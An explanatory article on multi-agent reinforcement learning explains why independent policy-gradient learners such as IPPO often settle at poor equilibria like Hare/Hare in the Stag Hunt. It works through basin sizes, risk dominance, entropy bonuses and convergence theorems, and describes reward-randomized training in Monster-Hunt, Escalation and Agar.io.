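# Policy gradient and Nash-equilibrium search in multi-agent learning: why independent learners reach poor equilibria, and what has been tried instead

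## Games, equilibria and policy-gradient learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, such as one that plays poker, steers a robot or writes one side of a conversation. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The most common way to improve it is policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters to make actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected.

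A single agent can rank its policies by the reward they earn, but with several agents that reward also depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore borrow a standard from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, some of them worse for every agent than others. Agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward often reach one of the worse equilibria, and sometimes reach none. Agents that each maximise their own reward may not produce an efficient collective outcome, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, count among the basic differences from the single-agent case.

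### Payoff tables and Markov games

The simplest kind of game can be written as a table of payoffs. Suppose two teams must each choose once, without consulting each other, between a new file format and an old one. Team A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B picks New | B picks Old |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks New** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **A picks Old** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most when all other players' policies stay fixed. If B picks New, A's best response is New, which earns 4 rather than 1. If B picks Old, A's best response is Old, which earns 2 rather than 0. The same holds for B, so New/New and Old/Old are both Nash equilibria. Old/Old is a poor equilibrium, meaning that every player earns less there than in another equilibrium of the same game. Neither team gains by switching alone, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. In a third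 equilibrium, each team picks New with probability 0.4 and earns 1.6 on average.

The deviation gain measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. It is the most any single player could gain by changing only its own policy:

deviation gain(π) = max over players i of [ best-response payoff of i against the others − current payoff of i ]

At New/Old, A would gain 2 by switching and B would gain 3, so the deviation gain is 3. This quantity, which many papers call regret, is zero at any equilibrium. It is zero at both Old/Old and New/New, so it can't be used to tell which of the two is better.

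Games differ in how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the payoffs add up to a constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss. With two players, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, so poor equilibria cannot arise. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, but poor equilibria are still possible. If both mismatched cells in the file-format table were changed to 0, 0, the teams' interests would coincide completely, but Old/Old would still be an equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so all players can gain or lose together. The file-format table and the prisoner's dilemma are both examples. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the players have no better equilibrium to reach, even though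 both prefer mutual cooperation.

Most games that interest machine-learning researchers unfold over time, and the standard model for them is the Markov game. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses a form in which all players act at once in each state. Each player then receives its own reward, and the game moves at random to the next state. The rewards and the probabilities of each next state depend on the current state and the joint action (the full list of what everyone did). An example is Commons Harvest, one of the simulated social dilemmas in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A player earns 1 for each apple it picks. A picked apple grows back with probability 0.025 if at least three others remain nearby, 0.001 if only one does, and never if none does, so taking the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone.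 The definitions above carry over, with expected total reward in place of a table entry, but a deviation now also affects which states come next.

### Policy gradient and PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the policy gradient as

g = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much more reward action a brings than the policy earns on average from s. E is the average over a batch of recorded play. In the file-format game, suppose both teams pick New half the time. Team A then earns 2 on average from New and 1.5 from Old, while its current mixture earns 1.75. The advantages are +0.25 for New and −0.25 for Old, so the gradient raises the probability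 of New.

In a longer game, the advantage must account for later rewards. A second network, the value function or critic, learns to predict the reward still to come from each situation. The simplest estimate of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s): the reward just received, plus the critic's prediction for the next situation (discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1), minus its prediction for the current one.

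A batch of play is reliable evidence only about policies close to the one that produced it. Taking many gradient steps on the same batch saves data, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, deals with this by removing the incentive for large changes. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises

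L = E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

In the batch for Team A's next update, half the recorded choices are New (advantage +0.25) and half are Old (−0.25). Raising the probability of New from 0.5 to 0.6 makes ρ equal 1.2 for New and 0.8 for Old, and L rises from 0 to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without clipping, going on to 0.7 would double L. With clipping, L stays at 0.05 and its gradient is zero, so the update goes no further. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping limits only changes that raise the objective, and changes that lower it still count in full. A then collects a fresh batch and starts again from 0.6. If B has made the same update, New is now worth 2.4 and Old 1.4, so the push towards New grows. A pair that starts at 0.3 moves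 towards Old instead.

In the original experiments, Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on step size on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without the limit and 0.82 with ε = 0.2.

### Several learners at once

In independent policy gradient, each player follows the gradient of its own expected return and treats the other players as a fixed part of the environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) does this with PPO. In the version described in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), every agent has its own policy, critic, observations and reward. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic information about all agents during training. The policies still act on local observations, and the critic is not used after training.

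Papers use the names IPPO and MAPPO for different reward set-ups. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines them for settings where all agents share one reward, so they differ only in the critic. Guo and colleagues run IPPO once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, and they also run MAPPO in games where the players' interests conflict. In these experiments, readers can't tell from the name whose reward a policy maximises. This matters much more than the critic's inputs, because the reward determines the objective, while the critic reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. In the open version of Commons Harvest, IPPO reached a return of 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the common one.

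Sharing all of the reward is not always best, though. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, agents earned a return of 0 with individual rewards and 970 with common rewards, but 1,780 when each kept part of its own reward and gave away the rest. Guo and colleagues suggest that common rewards make it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Many of these experiments train all agents on one shared network, so the learners are not fully independent.

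In self-play, a learner's opponents are current or past copies of itself. Yorulmaz and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any setting where all players run the same learning rule, as opposed to one where a learner faces an adversary that may do anything.

In every variant, when agents learn simultaneously, each one's learning problem keeps changing. If the other players' policies are frozen, one player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which Yorulmaz and colleagues construct explicitly by averaging the rewards and next-state probabilities over what the others are likely to do. The policy gradient is correct for that problem. After the next update, the others behave differently, so both averages change and the old gradient is for a problem the player no longer faces. As Garrido-Merchán argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), treating the other agents as part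 of the environment is therefore correct when they are frozen but wrong when everyone is learning.

The file-format game shows the error. Suppose A picks New with probability 0.7 and B picks it with probability 0.3. The slope of A's expected payoff is 5 × 0.3 − 2 = −0.5, so A should pick New less often. B's slope is 5 × 0.7 − 2 = +1.5, so B should pick it more often. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, A moves to 0.65 and B to 0.45. Both teams computed their gradients correctly, but A's change would raise its expected payoff by 0.025 only if B had stayed at 0.3. With B at 0.45, the change lowers A's expected payoff by 0.0125, and A's slope is now positive.

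In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) raise a second difficulty. An independent learner cannot always distinguish randomness in the environment from another agent's exploration, and in some environments this alone keeps it from learning the optimal policy.

### Where learning can end

Training can end at a good equilibrium, a poor one, or none at all. In the last case, the policies may keep cycling, or they may settle where some player could still gain by deviating. Policies that have stopped changing are therefore only weak evidence of an equilibrium. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, a simulated financial market with several learning traders, are careful to call the point where policies settle only "equilibrium-like". A more direct test is to freeze the other players' policies, train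 a new policy for one player, and measure how much that player gains. This gives only a lower bound on the gain from deviating, since a better-trained policy might gain more.

No general theorem guarantees that independent learners will reach an equilibrium. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists IPPO among the methods without such a guarantee when the policies are neural networks and all players update at once. Even a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium, is hard to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no player gains by committing in advance to ignore it. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method for independent learners can compute these equilibria to high accuracy in every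 discounted general-sum Markov game.

Their own algorithm does converge, with an error that shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/(3H+1)) after T episodes of H steps each. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game. These are worst-case results, and special structure can help. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in potential games where the players affect one another only through their rewards. In a potential game, a single function gives every player's gain or loss from changing its own policy. *NePPO* (2026) describes both convergence and the choice among equilibria as largely unresolved outside such classes of games, especially when actions are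 continuous.

Equilibrium-search methods look for strategies from which no player can profit by deviating alone, whereas policy gradient aims for high return against the current opponents. An early example is Nash-Q, which estimates the value of every joint action, computes an equilibrium of the resulting table in each state, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the value of that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the original 2003 experiments, Nash-Q converged in 100% of trials in a grid game with a unique equilibrium, while independent Q-learning, a simpler value-based learner, converged in 20%. In a game with three equilibria, Nash-Q converged in only 68–90% of trials.

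The drop points to a general weakness. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that when several equilibria exist, small estimation errors can change which one Nash-Q picks. A rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff may still leave one player badly off. Even an algorithm that always finds an equilibrium could return a poor one, such as Old/Old in the file-format game. In two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker, any equilibrium is as good as another, so policy gradient and equilibrium solvers are compared only on exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could win.

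### How PPO became the default

Around 2020, most work on cooperative agents used methods that learn a joint value estimate for the team, such as QMIX, which combines the agents' separate action values into one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO (IPPO), with a team reward, on 16 maps of SMAC, a benchmark in which a squad of StarCraft units fights the game's built-in opponent. IPPO beat QMIX on three of the difficult maps, although researchers had expected independent learners to do badly. On one of those maps, "corridor", IPPO won 80% of its games, while an early version of MAPPO won 0%.

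A year later Yu and colleagues measured 98–100% for MAPPO and 98% for IPPO on the same map, with QMIX at 84%, so the earlier gap probably came from the implementation rather than the critic. Their PPO variants matched or beat the established methods on most tasks in four cooperative benchmarks. In a football simulator's corner-kick scenario, MAPPO scored in 66% of attempts and QMIX in 16%. In five-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25 and IPPO averaged 20.8, which is the clearest evidence for a centralised critic.

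Both groups attributed part of the success to small updates. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO without clipping did poorly on all six maps they examined, and that lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. Yu and colleagues got the best results with few passes over each batch and a clipping parameter ε below 0.2. Both groups explained that with small updates, each agent's environment changes more slowly as the other agents learn. This is plausible, but neither group tested it separately from the other effects of clipping.

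The evidence comes from a narrow range of games. All four of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks are cooperative, with discrete actions and mostly identical agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves suspected that the SMAC maps lack the coordination traps of small matrix games, perhaps because a battle breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones.

Later work gave more reason to be cautious about benchmark results. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that policies given only the agent's identity and the time step, with no view of the battle, still did well on a range of SMAC maps. Such benchmarks are meant in large part to test how agents cope with hidden information. Yet Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined IPPO and MAPPO on 37 cooperative scenarios and found that only 43% required memory for a high return.

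Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, rank MAPPO among the most consistent of eleven methods on fully cooperative tasks, but it scored far below other methods on some of them. It scored 13 on a cooperative version of Pong, where QMIX scored about 200. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked it scored 0.3, while MAA2C, a related method with a centralised critic but no clipping, scored 488. MAPPO and MAA2C both ran with default settings, so tuning might close some of that gap.

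## The Stag Hunt: the starting point decides which equilibrium is reached

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game in which policy gradient usually ends at the worse of two equilibria, and it is small enough to work out why by hand. In the story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters are tracking a stag when a hare runs past. Each must decide at once whether to stay with the stag, which takes two hunters to catch, or grab the hare. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, write the payoffs like this, with a > b ≥ d > c and hunter 1's payoff first:

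| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | a, a | c, b |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | b, c | d, d |

In the example below, two hunters who both hunt the stag earn a = 4 each, and two who both hunt hares earn d = 1 each. If they split, the hare hunter gets b = 3 and the stag hunter gets c = −5.

If one hunter switches from Stag to Hare while the other keeps playing Stag, the switcher's payoff drops from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. If one hunter switches from Hare to Stag while the other keeps playing Hare, the switcher's payoff drops from 1 to −5, a loss of 6. Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare are therefore both Nash equilibria, but Hare/Hare is a poor one because each hunter gets 1 instead of 4.

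### The gradient and its threshold

Let x be the probability that hunter 1 hunts stag, and y the probability that hunter 2 does. Hunter 1's expected payoff is

U₁ = a·xy + c·x(1 − y) + b·(1 − x)y + d·(1 − x)(1 − y)

and its slope in x, which is the policy gradient when the policy is just this one probability, is

∂U₁/∂x = y(a − b) − (1 − y)(d − c)

With probability y the other hunter goes for the stag, and then joining in earns a − b more than taking the hare. With probability 1 − y the other hunter takes a hare, and then waiting for the stag earns d − c less. The slope is positive only when

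y > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c))

With the numbers above, the slope is y − 6(1 − y) = 7y − 6, and the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.857. If hunter 2 goes for the stag four times out of five, Stag earns hunter 1 an average of 2.2 and Hare earns 2.6, so the gradient lowers x. This change is correct for hunter 1, because hunting hare is the best response to that partner.

Hunter 1's slope does not depend on its own probability. It depends on the payoffs only through the differences a − b and d − c, so policy gradient has no term for how good an equilibrium is. For example, adding 100 to both a and b would make Stag/Stag worth 104 to each hunter but leave the gradient unchanged.

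In the file-format game, the slope is 5y − 2, so the threshold is only 0.4 and a 50–50 start lies above it. In the Stag Hunt, the same start gives each hunter a slope of −2.5, so both move towards Hare.

If both hunters' probabilities of hunting stag start above 6/7, both rise to 1. If both start below it, both fall to 0. When one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on who crosses the threshold first. For example, with a step of 0.1 times the slope and a start of x = 0.98 and y = 0.80, hunter 1 falls to 0.94 while hunter 2 rises to 0.886. Both are then above the threshold and climb to 1. From a start of 0.95 and 0.70, hunter 1 falls to 0.84 while hunter 2 rises only to 0.765. Both are then below the threshold, and the pair ends at Hare/Hare.

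### How large the good basin is

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule ends there. For exact gradient ascent on the two probabilities, a short calculation gives its size. Write u and w for the distances of x and y from 6/7. With very small steps, u changes at rate 7w and w at rate 7u. Adding and subtracting these gives

rate of (u + w) = 7(u + w)  and  rate of (u − w) = −7(u − w)

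The gap between the hunters' probabilities shrinks, while their average moves further from the threshold on whichever side it started. So the pair reaches Stag/Stag exactly when u + w starts positive, which means that x + y starts above 12/7. The limits at 0 and 1 do not change this result, because a hunter's probability rises to 1 only while the other's is above the threshold.

If all starting pairs are equally likely, the probability of success is the area of the corner of the unit square where x + y > 12/7. That corner is a triangle with two sides of length 2/7, so its area is 2/49, or 4.1%. For any threshold p of at least one half, the probability is 2(1 − p)².

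Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on this probability. With ε = (a − b)/(d − c), here 1/6, they show that policy gradient from uniformly random starts finds the better equilibrium with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). The proof relies on at least one hunter starting above the threshold, since otherwise both become less likely to hunt stag. The probability of such a start is 1 − (6/7)², or 26.5%. The bound is loose because it counts pairs such as 0.95 and 0.70, which don't reach the better equilibrium. For small ε, the bound is roughly 2ε, while the exact probability is roughly 2ε². Tang and colleagues conclude that a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random restarts to have a fair chance of success, but the exact probability implies a number closer to 1/ε².

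Here are both for the four values of c that they used, with a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 throughout:

| c | Threshold | Exact gradient ascent reaches Stag/Stag | Tang and colleagues' upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.07% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

They also ran PPO on these four games with ten random seeds each. It rarely reached Stag/Stag, and did so less often as c decreased. Ten runs can't confirm a figure like 4%, since at that rate they would include a success only about a third of the time. Uniform starts also overstate neural networks' chances. A newly initialised network usually gives both actions a probability near one half, where the slope is −2.5 for c = −5 and −50 for c = −100, so exact gradient ascent always fails from there.

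In other Stag Hunts, a larger share of starting points leads to cooperation. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started ordinary policy gradient from a 21 × 21 grid of policies, and 27.0% of the starts led to cooperation. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) uses a version in which each hunter chooses how strongly to commit to the stag. In that version, plain gradient play reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starts and the hare equilibrium from the other 45.

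The spread comes largely from the payoffs. If both hunters received 0 for every mismatch in the example above, with a and d still at 4 and 1, the threshold would fall to 1/5 and the good basin would grow from 4% to 92% of starting points. The equilibria and their payoffs would not change. A poor outcome in one Stag Hunt is therefore weak evidence of how often policy gradient fails in another.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

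The payoff-dominant equilibrium, here Stag/Stag, gives every player at least as high a payoff as the other equilibrium, and gives at least one player a higher one. The risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, is the safer one for a player who is unsure what the other will do. For games with two players and two actions, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) defines it as the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. That product is 6 × 6 = 36 at Hare/Hare and 1 × 1 = 1 at Stag/Stag, so Hare/Hare is risk-dominant.

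In a symmetric game, a simpler test for risk dominance is which action earns more on average against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. Stag earns −0.5 and Hare earns 2. This test is equivalent to checking whether the threshold is above one half, so by the area formula it also determines which basin is larger. The link between risk dominance and basin size is specific to small games. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* includes an example of a risk-dominant strategy with the smaller basin.

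The Stag Hunt is a potential game, and its potential function can be written as

Φ(x, y) = (a − b)·xy + (d − c)·(1 − x)(1 − y)

The slope of Φ in x is 7y − 6, which is hunter 1's policy gradient, and its slope in y is hunter 2's. If each hunter follows their own gradient, they therefore climb Φ together. Φ has a peak of height 1 at Stag/Stag, where each hunter's payoff is 4, and a peak of height 6 at Hare/Hare, where each hunter's payoff is 1, so Φ does not measure their welfare.

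Gradient learning does well when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) study a class of symmetric two-player, two-action games in which the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best. They prove that gradient descent from random starts achieves, on average, at least half of the best possible total payoff.

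Noise in learning also tends to favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 1993 the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, analysed populations of players who mostly best-respond to what others have been doing but occasionally choose at random. As these random choices become rarer, a population playing a two-player, two-action coordination game spends almost all of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

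The reason is that leaving Hare takes more mistakes than leaving Stag. In a population of 70 playing the game above and starting from Hare, about 60 players would have to switch to Stag by accident before Stag became the better reply. Starting from Stag, about 10 accidental switches would be enough to make Hare the better reply. If each mistake is rare, 60 at once is far less likely than 10.

These results describe the very long run, and leaving even the weaker equilibrium can take longer than any training run. They are better evidence about the direction in which noise moves learners than about what PPO will do in a million steps.

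### What softmax policies, clipping and entropy bonuses change

Real learners adjust their probabilities indirectly, through a neural network that outputs a score for each action and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. With two actions, the gradient with respect to the difference in scores is the slope above multiplied by x(1 − x), and the resulting change in x is multiplied by x(1 − x) again. This factor is close to zero when x is near 0 or 1, so a hunter who is nearly certain of an action changes very slowly.

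This changes the shape of the basin. Suppose hunter 1 starts at 0.99 and hunter 2 at 0.5. Under gradient ascent on the probabilities, the pair ends at Hare/Hare, because the probabilities sum to 1.49, which is less than 12/7. With softmax policies, hunter 1 barely moves while hunter 2 climbs past the threshold, and the pair ends at Stag/Stag. Solving numerically for the boundary shows that about 10% of uniformly random starts reach Stag/Stag with softmax policies, compared with 4.1% under gradient ascent on the probabilities.

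Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, falls in between, with 5.8% of starting points leading to the good equilibrium. In this model, an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. Softmax learners follow these dynamics if they use the natural gradient, which corrects for the slow movement of nearly deterministic policies.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the exact split for a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3. Replicator dynamics reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium from 26.4% of starting points and the risk-dominant one from the other 73.6%. Gradient ascent on the probabilities would reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium from 22.2% of starting points in that game. This is consistent with a theorem of Sakos and colleagues that, in symmetric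 games of this kind, gradient descent reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

All of these rules multiply the slope by a positive factor, so none can change its sign. Under every rule, the hunters fail if both start below 6/7 and succeed if both start above it. The choice of rule matters only for pairs that start on opposite sides of the threshold, so the success rate lies between (1/7)², or 2.0%, and Tang and colleagues' 26.5%.

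The same applies to PPO's clipping. At a 50–50 start, the slope is −2.5 with or without clipping, so the hunters still move towards Hare, but more gradually. When they start on opposite sides of the threshold, clipping can change which equilibrium they reach, because it makes their policies change at more similar speeds. In a rough model where each update shifts both hunters' log-odds by the same amount, 7.7% of starts lead to Stag.

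To test the effect of step size, Shcherbinin and colleagues rescaled the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the larger updates of a method they were comparing it with. Policy gradient's cooperative basin went from 27.0% to 27.2%. MAPPO's centralised critic doesn't change the update direction either, as long as each hunter keeps its own reward.

An entropy bonus does alter the slope. Many PPO implementations add a small reward for randomness, a coefficient τ times the entropy of the policy, so that agents keep exploring. For hunter 1 the slope becomes

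7y − 6 + τ · ln((1 − x)/x)

The extra term pulls x towards one half. That sounds useful for a pair stuck at Hare/Hare, but one half is still far below the threshold, so as the bonus fades the pair slides back. The bonus also weakens Stag/Stag itself. With τ = 0.01, a common setting, the threshold for a pair moving together rises only from 0.857 to 0.860. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.887. Above about τ = 0.23 the equilibrium near Stag/Stag disappears, and every pair, including one that had been hunting stag reliably, drifts to a mixture in which Hare is more likely. (Implementations usually rescale rewards, so these coefficients do not transfer directly.)

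Leonardos and Piliouras prove a general version of this for smooth Q-learning, which combines replicator dynamics with an entropy term. They ran it on a Stag Hunt that pays 3 each for two stags and 1.5 each for two hares, with a threshold of 0.6. The agents began near Stag/Stag with little exploration. Leonardos and Piliouras then raised the exploration rate and lowered it to zero, and the agents ended up at Hare/Hare and stayed there. Heavy exploration by only one of the two agents is enough to cause this switch.

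In another of their games, where the higher-payoff equilibrium is also the safer one, the same schedule moves agents to that equilibrium from any starting point. They show that exploration can improve or damage the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. An entropy bonus is therefore a reasonable remedy when the bad equilibrium has the smaller basin of attraction, but harmful in the Stag Hunt.

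### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The strongest general result on policy gradient in games of this kind is about convergence near an equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, consider games with any finite number of players, states and actions. Let π be the players' joint policy and v(π) the list of all their individual gradients. They call an equilibrium π\* second-order stationary when it meets a condition which implies that, for some positive number μ and every π close enough to π\*,

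⟨v(π), π − π\*⟩ ≤ −μ ‖π − π\*‖²

The left side is the inner product of the gradients with the displacement from equilibrium. When it is negative, the players' combined update points back towards π\*, and μ sets how strongly. Giannou and colleagues prove that if the players start close enough to such an equilibrium and use suitably shrinking steps, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds even when each player estimates its gradient only from the rewards of its own episodes. The expected squared distance to equilibrium then shrinks at a rate of 1/√n after n episodes. At a deterministic equilibrium, where every player always picks the same action in a given state, a modified update reaches the exact equilibrium in a finite number of episodes.

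Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt satisfy the inequality. Let p and q be the two hunters' probabilities of hunting hare, and x and y their probabilities of hunting stag. Near Stag/Stag, the left side is 14pq − (p + q), which is negative for small p and q. Near Hare/Hare, it is 14xy − 6(x + y), which is negative for small x and y. The third equilibrium, where both hunt stag with probability 6/7, doesn't satisfy the inequality, because if both hunters move away from it in the same direction, their gradients push them further away.

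The theorem applies equally to the good equilibrium, Stag/Stag, and the poor one, Hare/Hare, and its inequality does not compare their payoffs. The two equilibria differ in how far away a pair can start and still be covered. Around Stag/Stag, the pull points inwards at every distance up to about 0.20, a region that contains 3.2% of all starting pairs. Around Hare/Hare, it points inwards up to a distance of 1.21.

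Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why their guarantee has to be local. A game may have several equilibria or cycles that attract learners, so the outcome depends on where they start. The randomness of sampled rewards can also push learners out of a region they had already entered. The first reason is weaker in potential games. Sakos and colleagues prove that in almost all of these games, gradient descent converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point that gives each action a positive probability, but their result doesn't determine which equilibrium it reaches. Giannou and colleagues' theorem applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities, and they leave neural networks to later work.

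Getting more pairs to Stag/Stag therefore requires an update that can raise a hunter's probability of choosing Stag when the hunter's own gradient would lower it. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* makes the learners' measure of distance depend on their current policies. Both equilibria stay in place, but Hare becomes unstable, and all 81 starting points lead to Stag. Shcherbinin and colleagues let each learner account for how its partner will learn, which widened the cooperative basin in their game from 27.0% to 42.6%. Tang and colleagues keep the same update rule but train on altered payoffs, then bring the resulting policies back to the original game.

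## Monster-Hunt, Escalation and Agar.io: training on altered rewards

In the matrix Stag Hunt, each hunter makes one decision, and the starting policies largely determine the outcome. Tang and colleagues built three larger games around the same dilemma, in which two agents must act together over many steps, and used them to test a method that trains agents on altered rewards. In all three games the agents earn most by cooperating, but an agent that tries to cooperate alone loses.

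### Three games in which cooperation is risky

Monster-Hunt takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearest agent. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. If both agents meet it at the same moment, each gains 5. An agent that reaches an apple gains 2. The apples and the monster reappear elsewhere after each encounter.

Suppose an agent can step onto either the monster or an apple, and its partner reaches the monster at the same moment with probability q. The monster then gives an average reward of 5q − 2(1 − q) and the apple gives 2, so the monster is the better choice only if q is above 4/7. Two untrained agents wandering over 25 squares are on the same square only about 4% of the time, and at that rate an agent that meets the monster loses 1.7 points on average. The early gradient therefore pushes both agents away from the monster,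 which lowers q further.

In Escalation, one square of the grid is lit. If both agents step on it together, each gains 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If only one steps on it, that agent loses 0.9L points, where L is the number of steps the pair has already taken together. Leaving aside later rewards, the next step is worth taking only if the partner will take it with probability above 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L). This threshold is 82% after five joint steps and 95% after twenty. For every L there is an equilibrium in which the agents cooperate for L steps and then leave the path together.

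Agar.io is an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues used a version with two learning agents and five scripted cells that flee from them. The scripted cells are faster, so a lone agent catches few, but two agents can surround them. To do that, the agents must stay close together, where one can eat the other if it is at least 1.2 times as large. An agent's reward is the mass it gains. The standard setting also penalizes it for losing mass, but the aggressive setting does not.

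### Why restarts and exploration bonuses mostly failed

Plain PPO settled on the safe strategy in all three games. In the standard Agar.io setting, the agents first learned to hunt, sometimes side by side. Then one happened to eat the other and earned a large reward. Both policies became aggressive, and the agents ended up staying apart and hunting alone.

Tang and colleagues also tried running PPO from many random starts and keeping the best result, which they call population-based training. They tested several exploration methods too, including bonuses for rarely seen observations. In Monster-Hunt, none of these matched their proposed method. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, gave each method 20 attempts at the same game. PPO with restarts found only apple-eating, as did PPO with random network distillation,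 a bonus for observations that a second network predicts badly. MAVEN, a multi-agent exploration method, got as far as having both agents wait for the monster in a corner. In Escalation, neither restarts nor the bonus found a cooperative equilibrium.

An exploration bonus helps an agent that has not yet tried the right action, but the agents in Monster-Hunt have already met the monster many times and lost points because their partner was elsewhere. Garrido-Merchán describes the matrix version of this problem by holding one player's policy fixed, which turns the game into a bandit, a one-player choice among actions with fixed average payoffs. Exploration helps an agent find the best action in the bandit it faces, but the partner's policy determines which bandit that is, and an agent exploring alone cannot change it.

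### Reward-randomized policy gradient

Tang and colleagues change the rewards instead. In most games that people design, the reward is a weighted sum of a few events. In Monster-Hunt the events are catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone, and the weights are 5, 2 and −2. Their method, reward-randomized policy gradient, has four steps:

1. Draw several sets of weights at random, in Monster-Hunt with each weight between −5 and 5.
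2. Train a separate pair of agents with PPO on each altered game.
3. Let every trained pair play the original game, score it with the original rewards, and keep the best pair.
4. Continue training that pair in the original game. Its critic has learned to predict altered rewards, so the critic trains alone for a while before the policies start to change.

With weights 5, 0 and 5, meeting the monster pays 5 whether or not the partner comes, and apples pay nothing, so both agents go to the monster and meet it together. With weights 0, 5 and 0, they only eat apples. With 5, 0 and 2, the agents in most runs waited together in one corner for the monster. In a few runs they learned the best strategy, which is to find each other first and then chase the monster together. After fine-tuning, the full procedure reached this strategy every time. In Escalation, removing the penalty was enough, and the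 resulting policies needed no fine-tuning.

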